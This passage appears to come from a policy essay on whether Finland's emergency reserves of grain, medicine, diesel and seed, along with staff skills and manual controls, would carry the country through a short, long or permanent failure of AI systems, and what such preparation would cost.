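The reserve is also only part of the grain in the country. Richards estimates that all of Finland's stored food would last 29.5 months, which is longer than the longest wait in the table. The data behind this estimate are doubtful, and it assumes that people eat the animal feed. Still, it suggests that Finland would have enough food in most of these cases, and that people would go hungry mainly because nobody could get the grain off the farms, mill it and bring it to the cities. The second assumption, that officials can release the stocks as fast as people need them, therefore matters more than the nine months.

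### Days, months or for good

In a ten-day outage, patients with only a few days of medicine left at home would be in the most danger. Grain losses would depend partly on the season, since ten days without dryers in a wet August could ruin more grain than a month-long outage in winter.

If the failure lasts months, its length is a poor guide to how long people would need the reserves. Suppose the AI systems stop on 1 April and work perfectly again on 1 August. If farmers could not sow without them, the country would have lost a year's crop, and new grain would still be 13 months away when the systems return. A country that can sow by hand would get through the same failure with only a few months of shortages.

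If the failure is permanent, new supply and lower use must together close the gap, so that r + p reaches 1 in the formula S / (1 − r − p). This looks possible for food in Finland, where a typical grain harvest is about 3 million tonnes. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate a 44 percent loss for Europe without industrial inputs. A loss that large would leave Finland with 1.7 million tonnes. After farmers set aside seed, the rest could supply roughly five sixths of the population's food energy, provided people ate the barley and oats now fed to animals. Losing AI alone should do less damage than losing all industrial inputs, because tractors and fertiliser plants would still exist for anyone who could operate them.

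Finland imports most of its drugs, and a new harvest would replenish its grain but not its insulin. Even if the grain reserve worked well, most people with type 1 diabetes would die unless somebody in Europe could run an insulin plant without AI within about a year.

### What a reserve for an AI failure would contain

Most of what such a reserve needs takes up little space, starting with paper records. Every region would have a sealed, regularly updated list of what each warehouse contains, who has the keys and who may open it. Pharmacies would keep printed lists of the patients who cannot live without their medicine.

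Machines need controls that a person can use, such as a valve with a handle or a mill that starts from a wall switch. These controls cost little to include in a plant's design but a great deal to add once it is finished, so critical companies should require them on every machine they buy from now on. Old software is also worth storing. A laptop with a spreadsheet and last month's delivery routes works without AI and is much faster than pencil and paper.

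The reserve would also need spare parts, a lesson the National Emergency Supply Agency took from Ukraine. After an AI failure, the critical parts might be simple control units that let staff bypass the automatic ones. The 34 million litres of farm diesel and the 60,000 tonnes of seed also belong in the reserve, preferably stored on or near the farms that would use them.

The government considers it unrealistic to store finished food on a large scale because of its volume and short shelf life. It relies instead on the food industry to keep working, which makes the people who can run that industry part of the reserve. The decision calls for a plan to deal with shortages of critical skills, starting with a pilot project. It would be sensible to use that pilot to find out who can still do each job without software.

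Exercises would show whether any of this works. In September 2025 the agency took part in one that came close to a proper test. Staff had 12 hours to get medicines and medical supplies in Finland ready for transport to Norway, and they met the deadline. The exercises on fuel and food have not publicly produced a measured result like this. The obvious next step is to repeat the exercise without AI or ordering systems and time it.

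Annual exercises alone probably won't keep skills alive. Park and colleagues find that people keep 92 percent more skill if they do a fifth of their work without AI, though the absolute gain may be small if they would otherwise keep very little. But their simulations also suggest that regular AI failures make people considerably more skilled, which supports frequent practice over one large event a year.

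### What it would cost

Doing a fifth of all work by hand would be expensive. If a warehouse worker is 60 percent as fast without software, the company needs about 13 percent more hours. Few firms could afford this unless their competitors did it too, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. If only a tenth of the staff practised this way, the company would need about 1.3 percent more hours, and those workers could teach the rest.

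A national programme could be cheaper still. If each of Finland's 1,500 critical companies trained ten people for two days a year, at €400 per person per day, the training would cost €12 million a year, about 13 percent of what the energy levy should bring in from 2027. Two days a year is far less practice than the recommended amount in the model, so these people would relearn the work faster than others but would not be fully ready. The seed would cost perhaps €30 million, and the diesel is already in storage.

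Trained staff and manual controls are easier to justify than a large extra stock of grain because they are also useful in a cyberattack, a power cut or a war. All three are more likely in the near future than the collapse of an AI-run economy.

### False security

Large reserves can do harm if they persuade people to take more risks. Gruetzemacher hopes that good reserves will make leaders more willing to switch off a dangerous AI system, but they could also make leaders more willing to depend on one. A government with nine months of grain in storage may see less reason to pay for manual controls, and a company may lay off its last dispatchers because the state has a plan.

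Published figures encourage this mistake, because readers can take months of cover to mean months of safety. In the example above, the nine months of cover could last only about five, or be almost useless to a city whose mills had stopped. The agency could help prevent this by publishing the share of normal deliveries that companies managed in the latest exercise without software, alongside the size of its stocks. It could give the share as a national average, which would not reveal warehouse locations.

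### Reserve agencies that use AI

Reserve managers have good reasons to use AI themselves. Manner writes in the National Emergency Supply Agency's review that AI and automation offer "significant opportunities for improved preparedness" through better forecasts, incident management and optimisation of critical services. As head of Elisa, Manner has a professional interest in digital solutions, but the point is reasonable. An AI system could detect a looming shortage of an antibiotic weeks before a human analyst, or identify which of 1,372 medicines will expire next.

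Janne Känkänen, the agency's director general, is more cautious in the same review, saying that dependence on AI also makes society more vulnerable. Neither of them discusses what would happen to the reserve if the agency's own AI failed. With about a hundred staff, the agency would be tempted to let software keep the stock records, draw up the delivery plans and rank the requests for help. After some years, its officials might know the reserve only through that software, and an AI failure that made the reserve necessary would take away both the software and their knowledge of the reserve.

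Banning AI from the agency would be a mistake, because the agency would lose useful warnings every year to protect against a rare event. How staff use AI probably matters more than whether they use it. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students given free access to GPT-4 later scored 17 percent lower on exams taken without it than students who had never used it. Students whose version gave only hints did as well as those who had never used it. An official could similarly draft the release plan first and then ask the AI what is wrong with it.

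The agency could also switch off its AI for one unannounced week a year to check whether its staff still know what is in the stores and can get a lorry loaded.
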